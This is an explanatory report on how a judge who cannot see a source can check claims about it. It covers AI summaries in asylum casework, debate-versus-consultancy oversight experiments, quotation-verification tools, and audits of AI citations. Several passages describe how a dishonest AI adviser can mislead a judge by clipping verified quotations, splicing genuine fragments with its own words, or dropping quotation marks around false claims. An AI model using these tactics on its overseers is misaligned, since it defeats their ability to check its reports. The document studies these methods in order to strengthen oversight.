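# Which arguments can be checked by a judge who cannot see the source

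## The problem of judging claims about a source you cannot read

People often have to make decisions based on documents they have not read. A company board relies on its lawyer's account of a contract, and a minister relies on a civil servant's briefing about an inquiry. Language models have made this far more common, since a model can read hundreds of pages in seconds and report on them to someone who has no time to read them. The answer to how much that person can check without opening the document is spread across argumentation theory, the conventions of quotation and citation, and recent experiments in which people or AI systems argued about texts that a judge could not see.

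British asylum casework is a current example. An official at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides each claim after an interview, and a language model now summarises the interview transcript for that official. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The pilot summaries did not include references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple. Specialists read every pilot summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In a survey with 26 responses, 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

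All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, Open Rights Group reported that October in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The tool's summaries are now checked much less. Using the ministry's disclosures, Illingworth (2026) reported in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout and failed 45 of them. Open Rights Group put the share checked at 0.3%. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but Illingworth reached about the same figure by comparing the 203 checks with four months of average caseload.

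These caseworkers can open the transcript, and they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, the ministry told Parliament in a reply collected in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Yet the pilot group got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, a saving of 32%. Someone who already knows the outline of a case can read faster without skipping anything, so Illingworth goes a little too far in arguing that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. But when caseworkers do skim, they have only the summary to rely on for what they miss.

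### Three questions about a claim

Suppose a summary reports that the claimant gave two different dates for an arrest. The caseworker might first wonder whether the claimant spoke of those dates at all. If so, the two dates might still belong to two arrests, in which case there is no contradiction. And the claimant might have corrected the date a page later, in an answer that the summary omits. In general form:

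- Are the words there?
- Do they support the claim, in the sense that the passage, read in context, gives good reason to accept it?
- What did the adviser leave out?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An adviser can accurately quote a sentence that proves nothing, or one that seems to prove a great deal but is undercut by what follows it. The questions also require different amounts of knowledge. To find a sentence, a person or a program needs only the sentence and somewhere to search. Judging support requires understanding the surrounding passage, and noticing an omission requires some knowledge of the rest of the source.

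Even the first question is hard to answer when a summary is in the model's own words. According to a legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN, the asylum tools create new text rather than merely indexing or organising existing text, so there may be no sentence to search for. On the form specialists use to mark the summaries, a summary fails if it is useless for getting oriented in the case or scores too low for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score there cannot make it fail. The claimant is best placed to notice such an omission but never sees the summary.

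### What "checkable" means

In this report, the source is the document or whole body of evidence that a claim is about. The judge is whoever must decide about the source without reading it in full, and may be a person or a weaker AI model. A claim is checkable for a particular judge if that judge has the means to carry out some procedure whose result would probably differ if the claim were false. Checkability is therefore a matter of degree, and because judges differ in their means, the same claim about the same source can be checkable for one judge but not for another.

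The judge with the fewest resources has only the transcript of what the advisers wrote. This judge can still notice when an adviser contradicts an earlier statement or answers a different question from the one at issue. With a quotation tool, a judge can also confirm that a passage occurs word for word in the source. A judge may also have a few lookups, in each of which the judge or a trusted tool inspects one chosen place in the source. There may also be an opponent, a second adviser who has read the same source and gains by exposing the first one's mistakes.

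A judge who accepts a claim because the adviser has been reliable before, or sounds sure, is trusting the adviser. This may be reasonable, but the judge has not tested the claim itself. If the adviser would have written the same confident paragraph whether or not the claim was true, the paragraph does not help the judge tell whether it is true. The result of a check should not depend on the honesty of the adviser who made the claim.

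No check removes the need for trust altogether. The judge still has to trust that the tool works and that the copy of the source is complete, but these are narrower matters and easier to inspect than an adviser's good faith. An opponent's silence is harder to assess. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent cannot refute it, even if nobody quotes evidence for it. That seems right so long as the opponent knew the relevant page, saw any flaw, and had the skill to explain it, but a judge who counts silence as a check is assuming all three.

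### The ship's file

In an invented example, a ship sailed on 3 May with a cracked hull. A judge must decide whether the captain knew of the crack before sailing, but cannot read the 200-page file on the voyage. Two advisers have read it, and one argues that the captain knew while the other argues that he did not. Three entries in the file matter most.

| Date | Document | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Mate's log | "Told the captain the forward plate was weeping, though in this heat every plate weeps." |
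| 2 May | Surveyor's certificate | "Hull examined and found sound." |
| 2 May | Yard invoice | "Forward hold not entered; cargo in place." |

A plate "weeps" when moisture beads or seeps on its surface, which may or may not indicate a leak. The adviser who argues that the captain knew could quote the log only up to the word "weeping". A quotation tool would accept the fragment because every word of it appears in the log. The rest of the sentence gives the mate's own harmless explanation, which changes what a reader can conclude. Even the full sentence records only what the mate told the captain, and it does not mention a crack.

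The other adviser has the certificate, which is short, official and apparently conclusive. The invoice from the same day casts some doubt on it, because if nobody entered the forward hold, the surveyor can hardly have inspected the forward plate from inside. The invoice does not rule out that he inspected it from outside.

If the judge is allowed three lookups, one is enough to read the mate's sentence to the end, because the fragment shows where to look. But nothing in the certificate points to the invoice, so a judge who has never heard of it would have to guess that a yard bill somewhere in the 200 pages bears on what a surveyor saw. An opponent who has read the file can produce the invoice.

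### Experiments with a hidden story

Researchers have recreated this problem in experiments, mostly using one collection of reading-comprehension questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could reliably answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text, usually 1,500 to 6,000 words long, and wrote ten questions about it with four possible answers each.

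Two groups of readers then tried every question. Five people read the question and the options first, got 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and then got 5 more seconds to choose. Another three or five people read the text without a time limit. A question went into the hard subset if most of the hurried readers got it wrong but the careful readers agreed on an answer. The hard subset contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

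One question in the collection is why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man called Tate. The right answer is that he expected to collect a reward along the way, and the other options include that he needed a way back to Earth and that he respected Tate. Someone who has read the story can answer, but every option can seem plausible to anyone else.

Even the hard questions in QuALITY can usually be answered without the whole text. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, reused some of QuALITY's questions and found that most could be answered by extracting the right paragraphs. It had to add questions, such as who speaks the longest dialogue, to test understanding of the entire story. In ratings that Pang and colleagues collected, readers judged that the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two 81.3% of the time, but a third of the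 text or more only 26.1% of the time. QuALITY therefore suits tests of advisers who argue from short quotations. It is less suited to testing claims about a whole document, such as the claim that something never happens in it.

Michael and colleagues ran contests between people over hard questions about science-fiction stories. They kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often picked as the best distractor. The judge never sees the story. In debate, two advisers who have read it argue for opposing answers. The judge first states how probable each answer seems, and both advisers write an opening without seeing the other's. Then everyone takes turns until the judge decides to stop. An adviser gets 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 may be quotation that the software certifies as verbatim. Stories average 27,700 characters, so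 the quotations in a full round can reveal at most about 1.8% of a story of average length. The judge sees a round's speeches only once both are in, because a dishonest adviser often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal who was being dishonest.

The scoring gives the judge a reason to be candid and a reason to be brief. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally assigns to the correct answer, and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue, the score is

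log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Leaving aside the small penalty for each further round, a judge who stops at even odds scores −1. One who puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3, so a judge who feigns confidence risks a much lower score. The penalty matters because two advisers with unlimited time could quote the entire story, and the judge would then no longer be judging blind. Each adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that adviser's answer.

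The experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The adviser argues for the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. The adviser gets twice as much space as each debater, so a round contains as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training by human approval, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns whatever earns high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model may learn only to sound truthful.

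In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as advisers and both people and models as judges. Each session lasted three rounds, and the debaters wrote simultaneously in each round. A debater had 150 words a round, and a consultant had 300. The judge could ask questions in some sessions and only read the finished exchange in others.

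One can object that real advisers do not toss a coin to decide what to argue. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that the coin probably makes consultancy easy to beat. They added open versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it would choose. An open consultant can still mislead a judge by being mistaken, which is perhaps the more common way judges are misled.

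### Why fiction, and what kind of gap it creates

The stories are fictional so that the judge cannot already know the answer. A judge asked about a real war or drug might ignore the advisers and rely on memory, and the experimenters could not then tell whether the procedure had helped. Khan and colleagues chose stories mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their human judges were unlikely to have read, and never showed a person two questions about the same story. Using fiction seems to have kept human judges from knowing the answers in advance, since the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues recorded. Fiction is a less reliable safeguard when the judge is a language model, because the stories are in the public domain and may have been in its training data.

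Fiction also takes away background knowledge that a judge would normally use. Whoever judges the ship's file knows roughly how captains and surveyors behave and could reject an absurd account on that ground, but almost anything might be true in a science-fiction story. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, an adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different plot and the judge would have no way to find out. Fiction is easier to judge than real disputes in one respect, since nobody starts with a strong opinion to defend about Syme and Tate.

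The judge may be just as clever as the adviser and lacks only the text. Giving the judge the source would close this information gap, but it would not close a gap in skill, because a less skilled judge could have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran debates on two sorts of task. In one, the advisers had an article that the judge lacked. In the other, which included mathematics, coding and logic, everyone saw the same question and the judge was often a weaker model.

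Their reason was that the earlier work limited the judge "artificially", by withholding a text, and that such a judge is a poor model of a human supervising a machine that reasons better than any human. Michael and colleagues themselves describe their version of the expertise gap as limited. The criticism has force if the hidden story is meant as a rehearsal for supervising superhuman AI, but much less if the question is what someone can check about an unread document, because there the missing text is the actual difficulty. The artificial setup is also useful, because people who did read the story have fixed the right answer and the experimenters can mark the judge against it.

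Real cases tend to involve both gaps, one in access to the source and one in the expertise needed to assess it. Giving the judge all 200 pages about the ship would let them see the invoice. But a judge who has never been to sea could read the file twice and still not know whether a plate that weeps in hot weather should make a competent captain suspect a crack.

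## What a verified quotation proves

A quotation tool with a copy of the ship's file can search it for "the forward plate was weeping" and label the phrase verified if it appears there. "Verified" overstates the result, since the software has only compared two pieces of text.

### How a quotation tool works

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, advisers put quotations from the story between tags. Software removed the punctuation from the quotation and the story, converted both to lower case, and checked whether the quotation appeared in the story as one unbroken run of text. It labelled the quotation verified if it did and unverified if it didn't. The judge saw these labels in the argument and was told to trust only verified quotations. The software ignored passages in ordinary quotation marks without tags, and these counted as unverified.

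The advisers also saw the labels, from the next round on, and were instructed to point out when an opponent quoted nothing, so inventing a quotation was a poor move. The stronger advisers tended to use more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones more often produced quotations that matched the story badly or not at all. This competition seems to push advisers towards real quotations, but it does less to make them quote fairly, because an unfair quotation gets the same label as a fair one.

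Stripping punctuation keeps the tool from rejecting an accurate quotation over a stray comma, but it can also change the meaning. Suppose the mate had written, "The captain knew. Nothing was done." Without the full stop, the log reads "the captain knew nothing was done", and an adviser could get a verified label for "The captain knew nothing". Few files will contain such a pair of sentences, and a tool that kept full stops would reject the misquotation.

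Errors in the other direction are probably more common. An exact match fails if the adviser mistypes one letter or adds a word in brackets for clarity, as in "the forward [hull] plate was weeping". An unverified quotation may therefore be a slip rather than an invention. Such slips did little harm in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Among the verdicts that human judges got wrong, an honest adviser had used unverified quotations in 3% of the consultancies and in none of the debates.

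Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations in yellow and listed them in a side panel in the order they occur in the story. The panel shows the judge this order, which a label alone does not. If the ship's file were in date order, a judge could see that a quotation about repairs comes after the mate's warning, even if the advisers had quoted the one about repairs first.

A newer design prevents false quotations instead of detecting them. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes one such feature, as of November 2026, which developers can switch on in the company's Claude models. Software first divides the document into sentences. When the model makes a claim, it outputs a code for the sentence or sentences it is citing, and the software copies that text from the document. The model never retypes the passage, so it cannot alter the wording. Simon Willison, who writes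 a blog about software, credits Matt Yeung with naming this pattern "deterministic quoting".

In May 2026 Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee covers the link between a citation and a place in the document, but not the model's own sentences, some of which may have no citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract data with the feature to check that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee one. The feature also cannot cite a scanned page without extractable text, which would rule out a photographed logbook.

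The two designs also differ in who decides where a quotation begins and ends. Khan and colleagues' tool lets the adviser stop at any word, so it would verify a quotation of the mate's sentence that ended at "weeping". Anthropic's design quotes whole sentences by default, which would include the mate's remark about the heat but not a qualification in the next sentence. Developers can define their own blocks instead, which Anthropic suggests for transcripts. A block for each question and answer would suit asylum interviews, where the Home Office's pilot summaries had no references.

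### What a match establishes

A match shows that the quoted words appear, in that order, in the copy of the source that the tool searched. If the tool works and the copy is genuine, the judge can conclude that the adviser did not make them up.

After a quotation is verified, the judge still does not know whether the writer was asserting the quoted words, repeating someone else's or denying them. The surrounding text may retract the apparent claim. The document may also be wrong. The surveyor's certificate does contain "Hull examined and found sound", but the hull was cracked. A quotation tool gives the quotation the same label whether the certificate is true or false.

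The judge also needs to know which document the words come from. If a label identifies only the file as a whole, the words could come from the mate's log or from a letter by the owner's lawyer, which the judge would weigh very differently. Anthropic's feature returns the document's number in the list and the position of the passage, such as a range of pages, so the judge can tell which document is quoted as long as someone has listed the documents correctly.

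Short quotations prove less than long ones. The phrase "the captain knew" probably occurs in any 200-page file about a voyage, so the judge learns almost nothing about the crack from finding it there. An adviser who can search the whole file will find a three-word fragment to suit nearly any claim. A complete sentence that names the plate, the date and the person is much harder to find unless the file contains evidence of that kind.

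### How a verbatim passage can mislead

The simplest method is to cut a qualification, as the adviser does by quoting the mate's log only up to "weeping". This can happen without anyone intending it. When an argument ran over the word limit and no shorter draft was available, Khan and colleagues' software trimmed it. If the trim fell inside a quotation, the software closed the tag there so that the remaining part could still be checked for a match. The software marked the argument as shortened, but a judge cannot tell from the marker whether the missing words mattered.

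Reported and hypothetical speech cause a different problem, because the quoted words may express a view that the writer rejects. If the owner's lawyer wrote, "It would be absurd to suggest that the captain knew of the crack," someone could accurately quote "the captain knew of the crack" to support the opposite claim. Showing the whole sentence would prevent this, but it would not help with a long statement in which the mate repeats what the deckhands were saying and explains only at the start that these were rumours. The same problem arises in fiction whenever a character lies in dialogue.

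Words such as "he", "it" and "the plate" depend for their meaning on earlier text, which a quotation can omit. If the file includes the steward's crockery inventory, the words "one cracked plate" may well appear there. An adviser could then write that the mate "told the captain" about "one cracked plate". Both quotations would match the file, but the sentence would be false because of the word "about", which the adviser added and no tool checks.

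A passage can also be complete, sincere and clear, yet out of date. If the surveyor had withdrawn his certificate on the evening of 2 May, "Hull examined and found sound" would still be a verbatim quotation from a real document. Lawyers meet this problem constantly, because a later court can overturn a decision without changing a word of its text. They use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

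These faults call for different lookups. Reading the lines around a quotation will usually reveal a cut qualification, a reported view or a misleading "it". A certificate's withdrawal, like the yard invoice, could be anywhere in the file or outside it, and few ordinary files have anything like a citator. A judge with three lookups might sensibly use the first to read the text around the most important quotation, and ask the advisers whether a later version exists.

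### The evidence rules of competitive debate

American competitive debaters argue from quotations in front of judges who often haven't read the originals, and they have names for the common abuses in their rules. They call a piece of quoted evidence a "card". A card starts with a tag, the debater's own short statement of what the evidence shows, followed by a citation and then the body, which is the quoted text. A judge should expect the tag to be partisan because it is argument, but the citation and body have to meet stricter standards.

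The National Speech & Debate Association's guide for judges, *LD, PF, and Policy Debate Evidence Rules*, sets out those standards for three debate formats. A debater reading a quotation aloud must give the author's last name and the year. The written citation must also include details such as the author's qualifications, the title, the page numbers and the web address, where the original provides them. Debaters may skip parts of a quotation when reading it aloud, but they must have the full text at hand, with the parts they read marked, so that the judge or the opponent can examine the context. A debater who shortens the text with their own ellipsis loses the round. Private messages from an author to a debater are inadmissible, presumably because nobody else could check them.

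The guide names four offences, and an exact text match deals with them unevenly.

| Offence | What the debater does | Would a text match catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent evidence | Cites a passage that the original lacks, or cannot or will not produce the original | Yes, if the tool holds a genuine copy |
| Distortion | Adds or deletes words in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion, or adds words without brackets | Yes for added words and for deletions in the middle; no for a cut at either end |
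| Clipping | Claims to have read out the whole marked passage but skips parts of it | Seldom relevant in writing, where the judge sees the words themselves; a fragment passed off as a complete entry would still match |
| Straw argument | Presents a view that the author describes in order to refute it as the author's own conclusion | No |

The match is stricter than the debate rules in that it rejects a helpful word in brackets, which debaters may add. It is laxer in that it accepts the mate's sentence without its second half, which a debate judge could punish as distortion. They differ because the debate rule depends on whether the change alters the author's conclusion, and somebody has to read the original to decide that. A straw argument is an even clearer case of needing a reader, since every quoted word is accurate. Debaters may quote such a passage if they say at the time that it is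 not the author's conclusion.

The National Speech & Debate Association also has a procedure for having a judge check the original source. A debater who suspects distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping can lodge a formal protest during the round. The judge then stops the debate, examines the evidence and rules. The judge should vote against the debater who broke the rule, or against the side that protested if the accusation is false. Because a debater can lose the round by making a false accusation, a protest is some evidence of a real fault even before anyone has opened the source.

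The same idea would work well for a judge who can look up only a few quotations. The judge could check only the quotations that an opponent challenges, and penalize the opponent if the challenge fails. But a steep penalty also discourages justified challenges. An adviser who thinks a quotation is probably distorted, but is unsure whether the judge will find the change significant, may prefer not to challenge it.

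### The rule of completeness

Courts address selective quotation through the rule of completeness. Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if one party introduces part of a statement, the opposing party may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness should be considered with it. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has covered unrecorded oral statements as well as documents and recordings, and the missing part can be admitted even if the hearsay rules would otherwise exclude it.

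The rule is valuable largely because the opponent can insist on the rest of the quotation at once. If they had to wait for their turn to present evidence, the fragment might already have made its impression. In the ship's case, the adviser defending the captain could have "though in this heat every plate weeps" read out right after "weeping".

However, nobody has to volunteer the missing words. The opponent must know they exist and persuade the court that fairness requires including them. The rule would probably not cover the yard invoice, which casts doubt on the certificate but does not complete it, so the opponent would have to introduce the invoice as separate evidence.

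A consultancy has no opposing party to invoke such a right. The nearest substitute is a tool that prints a fixed number of lines before and after every quotation. The judge then has to read more, and an adviser who knows how many lines the tool prints can pick a passage whose qualification lies just outside them. The tool would still expose the easiest cuts, including the one in the mate's log.

### Invented quotations in court filings

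Lawyers and litigants who filed AI-written briefs without checking them have left a long public record of errors that matching a quotation against its source can catch. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly number fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

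These totals cover invented material of every kind, not only false quotations. They also do not measure how often errors occur, because Charlotin, with some exceptions, includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. Errors that nobody noticed are missing. A nonexistent case is much easier to notice than a misdescribed one, since anyone can look up a case to see whether it exists, but recognising a misdescription requires reading the case. The recorded number could therefore fall partly because mistakes have become harder to spot.

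The database separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresentation, and a judge's check that catches one can miss another. In *El Bitar v. Hernandez*, a federal case in Washington State in April 2026, Charlotin records two false quotations from case law and no fabricated cases. In *Ligon v. Meta Platforms*, from the same week, the only entry is one misrepresented case. Searching for the case names would have found nothing wrong in either filing, and searching for the quoted words would have exposed only the errors in *El Bitar*. Errors can also involve the evidence in a dispute. In *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, from January 2026, Charlotin lists four misrepresentations of exhibits or submissions.

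All three faults can occur together. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found nonexistent quotations, nonexistent or incorrect citations and misrepresented authorities in a single brief. The opposing party had listed them in a table with its reply.

Hicks sorts such mistakes by what it takes to catch them. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers a free tool that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists. Catching a real case that does not support the point takes a careful reader, and catching an overturned case takes a citator. Hicks adds that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will recognise a weak argument, such as a needless concession. The lookup tool does not check whether a quoted sentence appears in the case, so a false quotation attributed to a real case would pass unless the user also searched the text.

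A quotation tool cannot check a false claim once the writer removes the quotation marks, as happened in a Delaware case. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief containing fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The defendants pointed these out five days later, and the plaintiffs' lawyers then filed a corrected brief. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) explained in a July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the lawyers had deleted the quotation marks and kept the false statements. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 case for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. That case concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

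Counsel had insisted by letter that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Will ordered the lawyer who signed the brief, and the firm, to show why the court should not sanction them. A quotation tool would have flagged the invented passages in the first brief, but it would have had nothing to test at those points in the corrected brief, because a paraphrase has no exact words to check. A judge who relies on such a tool should therefore be more suspicious of a central claim without a quotation, particularly if the adviser had room to include one.

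### Quotations with and without argument

A judge might do better without an adviser's own prose if false claims can go undetected in it. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with three versions of their procedure, in which advisers could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, acted as adviser and as judge, and a selection step picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with argument alone.

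The poor result for argument alone fits the earlier worry about made-up plots. More surprisingly, adding argument to quotations made the judge perform worse. Khan and colleagues concluded that any free text makes the adviser with the wrong answer more persuasive. In the ship's case, that adviser would be the one who supplies the word "about" between two genuine fragments. The judge may also have done better without argument because advisers filled the space with further quotations, which showed the judge more of the story.

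Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept argument in their main experiments, since it is more natural for human readers and closer to how people would use such a system. They had selected questions on which every careful reader agreed, so the story usually pointed fairly clearly to one answer. The evidence in the ship's file is less clear, and a judge who received only "Forward hold not entered; cargo in place" would have to work out alone what a yard bill has to do with a surveyor's certificate. In a technical dispute, banning explanation could hurt the honest adviser more than the dishonest one.

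The ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, also used only a model as judge. The evidence on human judges is indirect. In a survey partway through the project, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. They may have been right to, but an adviser can exploit that trust by cutting a quotation short.

Labels help only if the judge heeds them. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations despite instructions not to, and revised the instructions to reduce the problem. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and may now follow such instructions more reliably, but the software could also return a failed quotation to the adviser before the judge sees it. The adviser could then correct a mistyped word, but would have to drop an invented passage or, like the lawyers in Delaware, remove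 the quotation marks.

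## Whether the quoted words support the claim

Suppose an adviser quotes the mate's whole sentence to argue that the captain knew, and the tool verifies the quote. The judge now knows what the mate wrote but still has to decide whether it supports the adviser's claim.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test of whether a cited passage *P* supports a claim *s*. The claim is "attributable to identified sources" if whoever makes it supplies *P* and an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

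A claim needs a definite meaning before anyone can apply the test. "He was 25 years old" doesn't specify who he was or when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues fill such gaps from the surrounding conversation. In their example, the claim becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The cited paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but readers can calculate it from those dates and will accept the claim.

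So a passage can support a claim it does not state if the reader can work the claim out from it, which may take some background knowledge. Another of their examples pairs the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes with a passage that gives the films' lengths as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Careful readers could disagree about whether the passage is enough to support the claim.

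A claim can pass the test even if *P* is false, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. The result can also depend on where the adviser cut the quotation, because the test uses *P* as quoted. If the adviser quotes only "the captain knew of the crack" from the lawyer's denial, the claim that the captain knew passes, but it fails when *P* is the lawyer's full sentence. A judge therefore has to apply the test to the passage in context.

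### Why "weeping" is not "cracked"

"According to the log, the mate told the captain that the forward plate was weeping" is plainly acceptable. "According to the log, the captain knew that the hull was cracked" is not, because the reader would have to add several things that the mate did not write:

- The captain took the remark seriously.
- The moisture came through the plate and did not merely condense on it.
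- It came through a crack, and not past a loose rivet or a worn seam.
- The captain realised this before sailing.

The log establishes none of these, and the mate's remark about the heat counts against the second. The sentence is still evidence, because a captain who has heard about a weeping plate is more likely to know of a crack than one who has heard nothing. But it is far from enough to establish the claim, and a judge who asks only whether the quotation is about the right subject will miss this.

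The adviser could make the weaker claim that the captain had heard the plate was weeping. The log fully supports this, but that claim doesn't answer the judge's question. The adviser would then have to argue openly that the weeping meant the plate was cracked, and the judge could assess that argument.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures to score a whole text with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang applied them to AI search engines in 2023, according to *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025).

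- **Citation recall** is the share of claims needing a citation that have one or more citations supporting them.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an adviser sends the judge this five-sentence summary of the ship's file.

| Sentence | Citation | Does the cited entry support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weather was hot on 1 May. | Mate's log | Yes |
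| On 1 May the mate told the captain that the forward plate was cracked. | Mate's log | No |
| On 2 May a surveyor certified the hull as sound. | Surveyor's certificate | Yes |
| On 2 May there was cargo in the forward hold. | Yard invoice | Yes |
| The ship sailed on 3 May. | None | No citation to check |

All five sentences are factual and need a citation. Three have one that supports them, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

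The precision figure depends on how much support a citation must give. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, counts a citation as relevant if it supports some key points of the sentence. The log would then count for the second sentence too, because it shows that the mate spoke to the captain about the forward plate. Precision would rise to 100% even though the sentence still contained the false word "cracked".

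Both measures also give every sentence equal weight. The sentence about the weather counts as much as the one about the crack, though only the crack sentence bears directly on what the captain knew. An adviser could raise both scores by adding trivial sentences with good citations.

### How often AI citations fall short

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, reached very different figures. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the pages its overview cited. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They did not address 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. One overview stated that Artemis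 II orbits the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Health questions gave a much worse result. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 of them to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), using a collection in which physicians had written marking criteria for each question. A model trained to classify statements as supported or unsupported could compare 12,175 statements with their cited pages, and it classified 47.1% as supported. Correcting for the model's errors raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

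The questions explain part of the difference. The health questions averaged 44 words and many were complicated, whereas over half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport. The scoring also differed. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim with the wrong link could pass if another cited page supported it. Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages cited for that statement.

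Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria and found that well-supported overviews were no more accurate or complete than poorly supported ones (correlation 0.01). Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One explanation they offer is that the model writes its answer first and then looks for pages to match. An unsupported health claim may still be true, but its citation gives the reader no reason to think so.

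Research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report, have a similar problem. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing support that had it, and found 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, had mostly good citations (87.6% precision), but its recall was 64.5%.

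Low recall can result from missing footnotes or made-up facts. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were statements that went beyond the material it had gathered, and the rest were citation mistakes. In the system with 7.1% recall, which ran on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were inventions. It typically attached a precise statistic to a page that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues also tested the components inside each system and found that those that summarised one document at a time did best. In one system, these components made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's component that summarised several search results together. This gives a judge some reason to be more wary of a claim that combines several documents.

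For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models research 130 questions. They then checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the share that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

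This factual check was strict. Software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and scored each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that drew on two pages could fail against both. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They blame information overload, but the strict check may also explain part of the drop, because an agent that has read more pages may write more sentences that combine them.

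In another audit, *DeepTRACE*, Venkit (2025) reported citation accuracy between 40% and 80% for AI search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes 78% to 94% from an earlier benchmark, which also supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. The scoring rules differ so much that a single error rate for AI citations would mean little. Even at the higher accuracy rates, a long report would contain several unsupported claims.

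### Errors in human scholarship

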